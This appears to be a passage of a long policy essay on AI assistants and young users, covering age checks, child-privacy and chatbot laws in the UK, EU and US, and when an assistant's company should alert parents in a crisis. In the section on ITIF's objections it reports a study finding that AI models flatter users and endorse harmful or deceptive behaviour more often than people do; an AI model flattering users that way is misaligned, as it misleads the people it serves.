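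A cryptographic proof of age offers stronger protection. An issuer that has already checked a person's documents, such as a government or a bank, puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. To show an assistant that the user is over 18, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential with an early enough date of birth. In a well-designed system, the proof reveals nothing else to the assistant, and the issuer does not learn which assistant requested the proof. Simpler versions already exist. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes reusable age tokens from Yoti, and Anthropic accepts Yoti's over-18 credential as one option.

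This largely answers the objection about anonymity, but it does not help adults without documents, because the issuer still needs evidence of their age. According to the Australian trial, facial estimates are too uncertain to support such credentials, and recent migrants and Indigenous Australians are less likely to have official ID. Some of the same people may also face larger errors from facial estimation. An evening student who has recently arrived in the country could therefore have trouble with both methods. A company that uses severe overrides should accept other evidence, such as a letter from the college, and let such users appeal to a person.

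### What a correct age leaves unknown

Even perfect proof of age would not show whether the user has the capacity to decide about the worksheet. In the earlier example of 400 users, giving plain answers to users aged 16 and over misclassified one user in four, assuming the company knew everyone's exact age. Errors in age assurance would add to those mistakes.

Age prediction uses behavior, but it doesn't measure capacity. OpenAI's model estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as when they log in and what they discuss, which don't show whether they understand what they lose by copying. If the model wrongly classifies a thoughtful 16-year-old as an adult, the result may happen to be fair.

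For homework, a company can accept the age a user gives and let everyone skip the guided steps. A 15-year-old who claims to be 18 only avoids an offer of guided steps that they could have declined anyway. The assistant will learn more about their capacity to decide from their answer to "Is this practice for a test?" than from proof of their age.

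## Meeting the law on children's design and data

A company that learns a user is 15 usually takes on legal duties toward that user. The main laws regulate things that affect a learner, such as what the assistant remembers, how it talks, how long a student can use it and which settings only a parent can change. None of them requires an assistant to give a student ten algebra answers or forbids it from doing so. Some of these laws set one age threshold and others set several.

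### Privacy law in Britain and Europe

The UK's Children's Code has applied in full since September 2021 to online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Its first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in design, following Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Code describes children's needs in five age bands (0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17), which are guides to development rather than legal thresholds. A company should explain a setting more simply to a 9-year-old than to a 15-year-old, but both get the Code's full protection.

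Under the Code, a company must either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or apply the protections to everyone. It must collect as little data as it can and start children on high privacy settings. If a parent can monitor a child's activity, the service must show the child an obvious sign when they are being monitored. Companies may not nudge children into weakening their privacy, but they may nudge them toward healthy habits, so a homework reminder would probably be acceptable.

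Article 8 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets 16 as the age at which a young person can consent alone to an online service's use of their data, but each country may lower it to 13. A 15-year-old in France, which chose 15, can therefore consent alone, while a 15-year-old in Germany, which kept 16, needs a parent's approval, although the two may understand the decision equally well. Article 8 applies only when a company relies on consent to process data, and it does not set a minimum age for using an assistant.

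### Privacy law in American homes and schools

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) sets a single age threshold of 13. A company needs a parent's verifiable consent to collect personal information from a younger child if its service is aimed at children or it actually knows the child's age. Many companies, including OpenAI, avoid this requirement by barring children under 13. A message that begins "I'm 9" may still give the company that knowledge, though a worksheet of missing-number puzzles does not prove that a user is 9.

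The Federal Trade Commission amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the service cannot work without the disclosure. The commission said this exception does not cover sharing data to train AI. Companies may not keep children's data indefinitely. These changes protect a 9-year-old's conversations without affecting what the child may ask.

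The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers records kept by schools that receive federal education funding, or by companies acting for them. Parents can inspect these records until the student turns 18 or enters college, when that right passes to the student. If a high school supplies the assistant and keeps its conversations as education records, the 15-year-old's parents may be able to read them. The 35-year-old controls their own college records. FERPA does not cover an assistant that either of them chooses to use at home.

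### EU rules on platforms and vulnerability

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this. They recommend private accounts by default, turning off features that encourage excessive use, and age checks proportionate to the risk. They also recommend that platforms not switch on built-in AI chatbots automatically for minors. The guidelines cover everyone under 18 but recommend designs suited to different ages. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, so a private conversation with an AI tutor may fall outside these rules.

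Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It sets no age threshold and protects frail older people as well as children. Of all these laws, it comes closest to a capacity gradient, because it depends on what makes a person vulnerable. The bar is high, however. Giving a child ten algebra answers would not meet it, but an app that used a child's fear of losing a streak to keep them awake night after night might.

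### When a tutor counts as a companion chatbot

The newest American laws are about companion chatbots, but they may also cover assistants that help with homework. California's definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601*, covers an AI system that gives humanlike responses, "is capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, game characters whose conversation is limited to the game, and some voice-activated speakers.

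Whether a system counts as a companion chatbot depends on what it can do, not what the company sells it for. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Their law firm, ZwillGen, expected in an earlier article that it would cover most of them, since users can prompt nearly any language model to act like a person. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, names ChatGPT and Gemini as products that can be companion chatbots.

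A 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT only about algebra is therefore probably using a companion chatbot. If a company's AI tutor discusses only equations and forgets each session, the company has a good argument that the tutor is not a companion chatbot. That argument becomes much weaker if the company adds a friendly character who remembers the student and asks about their day.

### What Adam's Law requires

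California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. A company must either determine each user's age or apply the law's protections for children to everyone. This requirement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most others take effect on July 1, 2027.

The company first determines age from a signal sent by the user's device or app store, which places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. If there is no signal, as may happen in a web browser, the company has to meet the standard in an earlier California law on social media. Eichen and Leong report that a user's own statement of age would not be enough under the regulations proposed for that law. The company could still use a stated age to decide who sees a homework reminder, since the law does not require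 such reminders.

For users under 18, four default settings apply that only a parent can change:

1. The assistant does not use earlier conversations in new ones.
2. It sends no push notifications.
3. A continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
4. Total use of the company's companion chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place, so a 17-year-old whose parents will not or cannot set one up is limited to two hours a day, even in the week before final exams. The limit will seldom matter if most teens' use is close to the average OpenAI reports, which is less than 15 minutes a day. It will matter most to students who rely heavily on the assistant because they have nobody at home to ask, and these students may also be the least likely to have a linked parent. They could continue on another company's assistant, since the limit applies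 to each company separately.

A company that applies these defaults to everyone instead of checking ages cannot lift them for a user until it knows that the user is an adult. The adult who studies in the evening would then have to prove their age to study for more than an hour without a break, so a rule written for children would override an adult's request.

For users under 16, memory stays off until a parent turns it on. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the company may provide memory by default if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the assistant from returning to topics the company considers risky. These teens may also reopen stored conversations, as long as the company does not use the conversations to build a lasting profile. The law requires companies to let parents shut off access for children under 16, but does not require this for older teens.

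The law lets an assistant remember preferences, including educational settings, so a tutor could keep giving a 15-year-old guided steps. But unless a parent agrees, it could not use the forty similar problems the student solved last week as a sign that they no longer need the steps. The June version of the bill was stricter and would have made deleting children's conversations within 48 hours the default.

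The company must also assess risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and it may not sell their data or use personal information to target advertising at them in conversation. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, discouraging breaks or using excessive praise. It must have a crisis protocol, which may involve notifying a parent. Larger companies need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

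The risk assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. It does not cover failure to learn a school subject such as algebra.

Adam's Law does not apply to a college that offers a chatbot exclusively for educational use. A 17-year-old freshman could use the college's tutor for three hours, but a high school's tutor would have no such exemption, even for a student who is also 17 and may be equally capable.

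### New York and Colorado

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a chatbot law on October 28, 2026, that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans 12 "unsafe" features for users under 18 and sets no other age threshold. The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, which is broader than California's definition. A product made solely for research or technical assistance is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. A general assistant does not qualify, and it is unclear whether an algebra tutor would.

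A good AI tutor could break several of these bans. The assistant must not imply that it has a professional relationship with the user or is an authority figure, so "as your teacher, I'd start with problem three" is risky. It also must not use "matters personal to the user" that it learned in an earlier session. If a student's upcoming test counts as a personal matter, a tutor that asks about it in a later session could break the law. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who finds it "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

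The bans apply to every user until the company confirms, using an approved method, that the user is an adult. A user's own declaration of age counts only if they say they are a minor. At least one age check must work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that penalties could include shutting a chatbot down.

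New York sets no time limits and gives parents no settings to control. A 15-year-old can study with an assistant all evening, but the feature bans apply even if the student or a parent consents.

Trade groups objected to the bill's scope. Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, argued on behalf of technology companies that the age threshold should be 13, to avoid cutting teenagers off from information. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* pointed out that an earlier version had no exemption for educational tools, and the law as passed has none either. Supporters had a reason to cover these tools. According to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to take the answers as advice from a trusted friend. That is a good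 reason to cover a general assistant, but a weak one to cover a tutor that discusses only equations.

Colorado's law uses the broadest label of the three, "conversational artificial intelligence service," for publicly accessible systems that primarily simulate human conversation (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). The governor signed it on May 29, 2026, according to Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), and it too takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies must estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods and keep reminding minors that they are talking to an AI, according to a July summary by the Colorado General Assembly (2026). The law also bans rewards at unpredictable intervals that encourage children to keep using a service.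 An AI tutor could still award a badge for a finished worksheet, but it should not award surprise badges to keep a child online.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It remains a bill, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. Under the bill, children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent manages. Teenagers would need a parent's consent. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), teens without a family account would be locked into the most protective settings. Companies would also have to close existing teen accounts that lack consent.

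The GUARD Act would set a single age cutoff at 18, banning AI companions for anyone younger and requiring companies to verify every user's age. It cleared its Senate committee unanimously in April 2026 but has not become law. The House passed a separate package, the KIDS Act, in June, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

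The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes both Senate bills. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that Congress would be choosing one way to supervise children for all parents. Under the CHATBOT Act, family accounts must offer parents a full record of a teen's conversations. EFF warns that these records would attract hackers and people involved in lawsuits or family disputes, and points out that a 17-year-old needs no parental permission to borrow a library book or search the web. It also expects companies to demand IDs or face scans from everyone, because they could be liable if they had reason to believe a user was a minor. EFF similarly criticizes the GUARD Act for requiring every user to prove their age before using an assistant.

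The sponsors answer that parents, "not Big Tech," should be in charge (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*). EFF overstates its case when it claims that the bill treats a high school senior like an elementary school student, since only younger children must have a family account. But the objection about records is sound. Most parents of a 17-year-old could not justify demanding a complete transcript, and parents who only want the assistant to teach algebra do not need to read every conversation.

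### The veto of AB 1064

Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have banned companion chatbots for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of behavior such as encouraging self-harm, sexually explicit conversations and excessive flattery. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), Newsom supported the aim but thought that such broad restrictions might unintentionally keep minors from using these tools at all, and that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely and judge what it produces.

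Opponents of the bill had argued that companies would respond by shutting out minors, who would then lose tutors and translation tools. Because the bill targeted systems that put a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy, they also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who wants to know if Santa is real.

Supporters replied that they had already narrowed the bill to the most harmful behavior. They also argued that ordinary assistants often have companionship features, and pointed to lawsuits over teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, in one case ChatGPT. Exempting general assistants would have left out some of the cases that prompted the bill.

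The supporters were right about scope, but Newsom had the better argument about the standard. No company can show that a language model is incapable of flattering a child. Adam's Law still covers general assistants, but it mostly requires "reasonable measures" to prevent bad behavior, which a company can take without banning 15-year-olds.

### ITIF's objections to age checks, time limits and flattery rules

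ITIF published its objections in August, before Newsom signed Adam's Law. It opposes age checks for all users, partly on privacy grounds, and prefers a flag that parents can set on a child's device and that apps must follow. California's device signal is similar, except that device makers must ask for everyone's age. ITIF's version is better for the evening student's privacy, but it protects only children whose parents set the flag.

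ITIF argues that government time limits undermine parents' authority, invite First Amendment challenges and are easy to evade with a second account. The first objection is weak against Adam's Law, because parents can change the limits. A better objection is that teenagers whose parents never link an account cannot change the limits, whatever their age or reasons.

ITIF also calls sycophancy too vague to regulate, because "please" and "thank you" may seem polite to one user and sycophantic to another. The final California text dropped the word and refers instead to praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context." Telling a student that a correct answer is correct is clearly allowed under that wording.

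ITIF adds that a study in *Science* found people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. The Assembly committee cites the same study for the opposite conclusion, that companies profit from a feature that harms their users. The study found that AI endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people did, and that users trusted the flattering models more. The committee's argument is persuasive, but the committee itself says the harm is not confined to vulnerable people, so the argument is also a reason to stop an assistant from flattering the 35-year-old.

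### Limits on the company and limits on the child

Some of the duties in these child-protection laws restrict what a company may do to a child. Others restrict the child, and only those are overrides. The table shows how the main American rules and proposals would affect the 15-year-old.

| Rule | Whom it mainly limits | Effect on the 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| No sale of children's data (California) | Company | None while studying |
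| Risk assessments and audits (California) | Company | None, unless the company withdraws a feature |
| No claims to be human (California, New York) | Company | A more honest assistant |
| Memory off until a parent allows it (California, under 16) | Both | More privacy, but a tutor that forgets their progress |
| One hour per session and two hours a day (California) | Child | Help stops, even with homework due in the morning |
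| Parental consent for an account (CHATBOT Act) | Child | No account if a parent refuses or never replies |
| Full conversation records in family accounts (CHATBOT Act) | Child | Less privacy from parents |
| No AI companions under 18 (GUARD Act) | Child | No access to products the ban covers |

Limits on the company are much easier to justify. A 15-year-old loses nothing worth having when a company is barred from selling their data, so nobody needs to show that the teenager lacks capacity. For the same reason, it is hard to see why most of these protections should end at 18. A company that gives them to everyone avoids some of the harm from wrong age estimates.

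Limits on the child need the same kind of justification as any override. Given the evidence on calm decisions, California's rules, which change at 16, are a better model than a single cutoff at 18, but that change applies to memory and to shutting off access, not to time limits. The legislature could let students that age extend their own daily limit, perhaps only if they choose to before the evening begins.

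Until then, a company has to enforce the limit, but it can show the 15-year-old how much time is left before they start the worksheet and let them save their work before the session ends. It should also tell them that the limit comes from California law, but it would be dishonest to give that reason for refusing to provide the ten answers.

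## Deciding when to tell a parent

Adam's Law gives parents control over several of a child's settings but doesn't let them see what the child types. When a conversation raises a safety concern, the company has to decide whether to send the parent a message about it, called a parental notification. Doctors have long faced the same choice with teenage patients, and researchers have studied how teenagers behave when they think a doctor might tell their parents.

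### What teenagers hold back

In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues played 562 students at three suburban California high schools a recording of a visit to a doctor. They randomly assigned each student to a version in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with conditions, or did not mention it. In an anonymous questionnaire afterwards, 46.5 percent of those who heard a promise of either kind were willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard none. The share willing to see the doctor again was 72 percent after the complete promise, 62 percent after the conditional one and 53 percent after none.

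Doctors can't honestly promise complete confidentiality, because they have to act if a patient is in serious danger. They can either explain the limits or say nothing, and the students who heard about the limits were more willing to return than those who heard nothing. A company that sends alerts can't honestly promise complete confidentiality either, and it should explain the alerts before a teenager confides in its assistant.

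The trial measured students' intentions after an imaginary visit, and even with a promise, most intended to keep sensitive subjects to themselves. Some teenagers may type things to a chatbot that they would never tell a doctor in person, so the trial cannot show how much they would hold back from an assistant linked to a parent's account.

Reddy and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, asked 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinics told parents about requests for prescription contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent (56 percent of 17-year-olds) said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. Eleven percent said they would delay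 or give up tests or treatment for these diseases, even though the researchers had made clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives. Alerting parents about one subject may therefore stop teenagers from asking about others.

The medical news site MDedge describes a later survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states. About 60 percent said their parents already knew they were using the clinic. Most said if the law required notification, they would keep using the clinic or switch to over-the-counter methods such as condoms, and just about 1 percent said their only reaction would be to stop having sex.

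Both surveys missed any girls who had stayed away from clinics because they feared discovery. The surveys are good evidence against telling parents when a child asks about contraception, but weak evidence about alerting parents in the rare cases when a child's life is in danger, since a teenager in despair may weigh the risk of discovery differently.

### The Axon case

There is also evidence of how teenagers actually behaved when the rules changed. After Victoria Gillick won on appeal in December 1984, the health department told doctors not to give girls under 16 contraceptives without a parent's consent, except in an emergency or with a court's permission. According to the High Court in *R (Axon) v Secretary of State for Health* (2006), the number of girls under 16 seeking contraceptive advice fell from 1.7 to 1.2 per thousand residents. The House of Lords reversed the ruling after ten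 months, but attendance did not recover until 1988–89 at the earliest. The temporary rule required parents' consent as well as their knowledge, so the fall probably overstates the effect of notification alone.

Sue Axon, a mother of five who regretted an abortion of her own, asked the High Court to limit doctors' duty of confidentiality to patients under 16. She wanted doctors to tell parents before giving advice or treatment on contraception, sexually transmitted infections or abortion, unless telling them might harm the child's health. Mr. Justice Silber refused. One of his reasons, which applies directly to chatbots, was that a girl would have to describe her problem before she learned whether the exception covered her, and this uncertainty might keep her from seeing a doctor at all.

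Silber adapted the Fraser guidelines to all three kinds of treatment. He added that if a young person will not involve a parent, the doctor should make every effort to help them find another adult, such as a relative or a youth worker. He also held that once a young person can make the decision themselves, their parents have no right to be told unless the young person wants them to be.

In *Adolescent Consent and Confidentiality in the UK*, Cave argues that this last point could cause problems if courts apply it to refusals of treatment. She distinguishes competence to consent to treatment from competence to consent to disclosure. The distinction matters in a crisis, because a 15-year-old may be too distressed to make a sound decision about their safety but still know how their father would react to an alert.

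### What doctors do now

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, states in *0–18 years* that doctors owe children the same duty of confidentiality as they owe adults and must disclose no more than necessary. A child's age does not by itself justify telling a parent. *Safeguarding children*, by the doctors' defense organization Medical Protection, quotes the GMC's test for disclosing information without consent. Doctors must weigh the harm of silence against the harm that disclosure may do to the patient and to trust between doctors and patients of all ages.

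The GMC's *Protecting children and young people* requires doctors who suspect abuse or neglect to tell an appropriate agency promptly. They should not wait for consent if the delay might put a child at risk of significant harm. Telling an agency is safer than telling a parent when the parent may be the abuser.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (2024) advises pediatricians to respect a teenager's request for confidentiality where the law requires or permits it, but to break confidentiality, within the law, when the patient's safety requires it. The Academy's *Have a Conversation With Your Patient About Suicide Risk* explains how to do this when a clinician detects a suicide risk. The clinician has to tell the parents, but should talk to the patient first. The patient can choose which of them tells the parents and whether the other is in the room. If the patient is afraid of getting into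 trouble, the clinician speaks to the parents separately to judge their reaction and ability to keep the child safe.

A pediatrician can talk with a teenager privately and then meet with the parent. A chatbot can also talk with the teenager, but the company behind it can't hold that meeting. It sends the parent a message and usually doesn't learn what happens next. The company therefore needs a stronger reason than a pediatrician does to involve a parent the teenager is afraid of.

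### How ChatGPT alerts a parent

ChatGPT sends safety alerts to a parent only if the parent's account is linked to the teen's. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced alerts for self-harm. In July 2026 the company added alerts for accounts it bans over violent activity, and in August it added alerts for signs of eating disorders. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how a self-harm alert works:

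1. Software detects messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm.
2. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case for signs of acute distress.
3. If they find such signs, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message or push notification.

According to OpenAI, reviewers also check concerns about eating disorders before an alert goes out, but the process for banned accounts may differ. The parent receives a brief description of the type of concern, any action taken on the account and, where available, sources of support. The alert contains none of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff cannot provide a transcript. Alerts are on by default but may not work for the first few hours after the accounts are linked. They are not real-time monitoring, and outside testers have reported failures.

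The trigger for violence alerts is clearer than the one for eating disorders. A violence alert follows a ban, and OpenAI does not intend it to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. The eating-disorder trigger is "behaviors that may be associated with disordered eating" and could signal a health concern. A 15-year-old who asks how many calories are in a sandwich cannot easily tell whether the question counts. There is a case for involving parents early, since anorexia can undermine capacity, as the judges in *Re W* noted. But OpenAI should publish examples of what does and does not lead to an eating-disorder alert, as it has for violence.

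### The notification clause of Adam's Law

The crisis protocol that Adam's Law requires must include a clear referral to a service such as a suicide hotline. A company must do more if it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. Under the final text on GovBuddy, it must then take at least one of these actions:

- If the child's account is linked to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable, provided that this does not risk serious harm to the child. The company must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
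- Give the child streamlined access to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or a way to reach a crisis helpline directly from the child's own device.

A company that connects the child to a crisis line has met this requirement even if it never contacts the parent, so press accounts that say companies must always alert parents are wrong. If no parent has linked an account, or an alert would put the child in serious danger, the crisis line is the only action left.

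An earlier version of the bill was much closer to those press accounts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing, companies would have had to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs that a child was at substantial risk of a "covered harm," which included financial harm and unlawful discrimination. A parent might have received an urgent alert because a 16-year-old seemed likely to lose money in a scam. Legislators were right to narrow the clause, since frequent alerts about lesser problems would make it harder for parents to recognize an emergency.

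Companies must also tell children with linked accounts, in language suited to their age, that a parent may hear about "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being." This wording is much broader than the threat that triggers the clause. A teenager could reasonably take it to include sex, alcohol or a bad grade, and so face the uncertainty that worried Silber. A company could avoid this by adding examples, such as "We may contact your parent if we think you are about to seriously hurt yourself. We won't contact them about homework or questions about sex."

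The company has a separate duty to notify a parent if it knows from a child's conversations that a death or serious self-harm has occurred. It must do so if practicable, and as soon as practicable, unless it has already notified a parent. This duty applies whether or not accounts are linked, and the company cannot offer a crisis line instead. There is no explicit exception for a parent who might harm the child. That is a serious gap when the child has survived, and the words "if practicable" may not be enough to fill it.

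The company must keep any record of conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, and must do the same after alerting a parent to an imminent threat. The law also preserves parents' right to request a child's personal information under California's privacy act. A parent may therefore later learn far more from the stored records than from the alert, so a company should not promise teenagers that their parents will never see what they wrote.

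### What an alert can gain and lose

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 and whose parents welcomed the legislation, according to the California State Senate. The case for alerts is that a parent who knows something is wrong can stay with a child overnight, make the home safer and take the child to a doctor, none of which an assistant can do. The American Academy of Pediatrics says parents are commonly unaware of a child's suicidal thoughts. A teenager in acute distress may also lack the capacity to decide whether to accept help, so a soft paternalist could support an alert even against the teenager's wishes.

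But some teenagers will say less if they know about the alerts. In the trial by Ford and colleagues, about one in seven of the students who would have returned to a doctor promising complete confidentiality would presumably not have returned to one promising it with conditions. As a rough illustration, suppose 70 teenagers in danger would confide in an assistant that never told anyone, and 60 in one that might tell a parent. Alerts are worthwhile if they do more good for the 60 than the other 10 lose by staying silent. When a life is at risk, a parent's help may be worth much more than anything the assistant can offer, so alerts can be worthwhile even though fewer teenagers confide. A teenager asking about contraception mostly needs accurate information, so an alert would add little, and many more teenagers might stop asking.

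Abusive homes are a harder problem because a violent father could learn from an alert that his child has been talking about the family. OpenAI's reviewers cannot see the home, so they can only look for signs of abuse in the conversation. The assistant could ask, "Would it be safe for your dad to know about this?" Some teenagers will falsely say no to prevent an alert, but the company can believe them and still connect them to a crisis line, where a trained person can find out more.

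ChatGPT makes this problem worse by letting a teen link to only one parent or guardian. If that adult is the danger, no second adult can receive the alert. OpenAI could let teenagers name another trusted adult in advance, such as a grandmother or an aunt. This would follow Silber's advice to help a young person find other support, and would give some teenagers less reason to unlink their accounts.

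OpenAI admits there will also be false alarms, but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. That principle is reasonable for a stated plan, but it doesn't determine how much evidence a company needs before alerting a parent, because danger is rare among the many conversations its software scans.

In an invented example, 50 of 100,000 linked teenagers are in serious danger in a given month. The software flags 45 of them, along with 1 percent of the others, or about 1,000 teenagers. If reviewers then pass on 40 of the 45 real cases and 5 percent of the mistaken flags, parents receive 90 alerts, of which 50 are false. Without review, parents would receive more than 1,000 alerts, nearly all false. But the reviewers also dismiss five teenagers who are in danger and delay help for the other 40. The assistant should therefore offer a crisis line immediately, before anyone reviews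 the conversation.

After a false alarm, a teenager may have to explain a private remark to a frightened parent and may not confide in the assistant again. The parent may also take the next alert less seriously.

Schools that monitor students' accounts for signs of self-harm face similar choices. Their software may flag an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* because it contains the same words as a plea for help. A counselor who knows the class can recognize the assignment before calling home, whereas a chatbot company's reviewers see only the conversation. Schools also cannot judge the software by counting its alerts, because some flagged students would have found help anyway, and other students may have stopped writing about their feelings on school accounts. A better test would compare similar schools with and without the software, counting how many students ask for counseling and how many come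 to serious harm.

### A shortcut on homework

Suppose the 15-year-old asks for ten algebra answers every night for a month. The company should not tell a parent. Copying endangers nobody, and OpenAI reserves its alerts for high-risk situations. The parent can learn about the copying by asking to see the work or talking to the teacher. The assistant can suggest that the student ask a parent or teacher for help before the exam, and let the student decide.

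The 9-year-old's parent has a better claim to know how homework is going. The company could offer a weekly summary of the topics the child practiced, as long as it tells the child about it. A line such as "Practiced missing-number puzzles on three days" is enough for a parent to start a conversation about school. The parent does not need a transcript, which might include the child's remarks about a friend or a frightening dream.

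### A question about contraception

Suppose the 15-year-old asks how to get contraception without their mother finding out. The assistant should answer accurately, explain where they can see a clinician in confidence, and suggest once that they talk to a parent or another trusted adult. It should not alert the mother. Contemporary Pediatrics' *AAP updates guidance on contraception for adolescents* reports that 27 US states explicitly let minors consent to contraceptive care, and another 19 let certain groups of minors do so. The assistant should check which rules apply where the user lives before promising that a visit will be confidential.

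The assistant does not need to run a Gillick test, because it is giving information, not a prescription, and a clinician will assess the patient's capacity before treating them. Sue Axon's objection still has some force, since a parent who would have been kind and helpful may never hear about the question. But the company cannot tell that parent without also telling parents who would react badly, and the Wisconsin survey suggests that many girls would avoid services if they expected their parents to be told.

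The answer changes if the user says an adult is pressuring them to have sex. That is a child-protection concern, so the assistant should direct them to a helpline or agency that deals with abuse. It should not assume that the linked parent is safe to tell. If the 9-year-old asked for contraception for themselves, the request alone would raise the same concern.

### A stated plan for suicide

Suppose instead that the 15-year-old stops halfway through the worksheet and types that they plan to end their life tonight. The assistant should drop the algebra, ask whether they are safe right now and whether anyone is with them, and connect them directly to a crisis line. It should also tell them that a trained person may review the conversation and that their parent may hear about it. Some teenagers will stop replying when they learn this, so the assistant should connect them to the crisis line first.

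If the reviewers find the threat credible and see no sign that the parent is dangerous, the company should alert the parent even if the teenager objects. The possible harm is immediate and irreversible, and acute distress casts doubt on whether the choice is the teenager's own. The assistant can still follow the pediatricians' practice of offering a choice about how the parent finds out. It might help the teenager write the message or suggest telling the parent in person, but it should not hold back the alert while they decide.

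In the alert, the company should tell the parent that the danger is urgent and that they should stay with the child and get help, but it should leave out the reasons. A parent can keep the child safe tonight without learning from a company that the child is gay or has just gone through a breakup.

If the teenager says the parent is violent, or has no linked parent, the company should rely on the crisis line and, where necessary, emergency services. In 2025 OpenAI said it was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. A company should settle this before it starts sending alerts, because a parent may be asleep with the phone switched off.

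If a student types "this homework makes me want to die" without stating a plan, the assistant should ask whether they mean it. If they say they are only fed up with algebra, it should return to the worksheet unless something else in the conversation is worrying. A 17-year-old with a plan should get the same response as the 15-year-old, because making more mature decisions when calm offers little protection in a crisis. OpenAI stops sending parental alerts once it identifies the user as 18 or older. The user can then choose a Trusted Contact to receive alerts instead.

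## Deciding when to override an adult in crisis

When a 35-year-old is in danger, there is usually no parent to alert. Suppose that, halfway through the algebra worksheet, the evening student types, "My partner left today and I can't see the point anymore. How many of my sleeping pills would be too many?" An assistant could usually answer a question about safe doses much as a pharmacist would. In this case it should withhold the number, even though adults normally have the final say over their own affairs. A soft paternalist can accept this if the crisis has temporarily reduced the student's capacity to decide.

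### From Mill's bridge to a bottle of pills

Mill's officer could step in because the man did not know the bridge was unsafe. The student may know what the pills would do, so ignorance can't justify the override here. The case is closer to Mill's exception for people in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty," who may hear a warning but be unable to use it.

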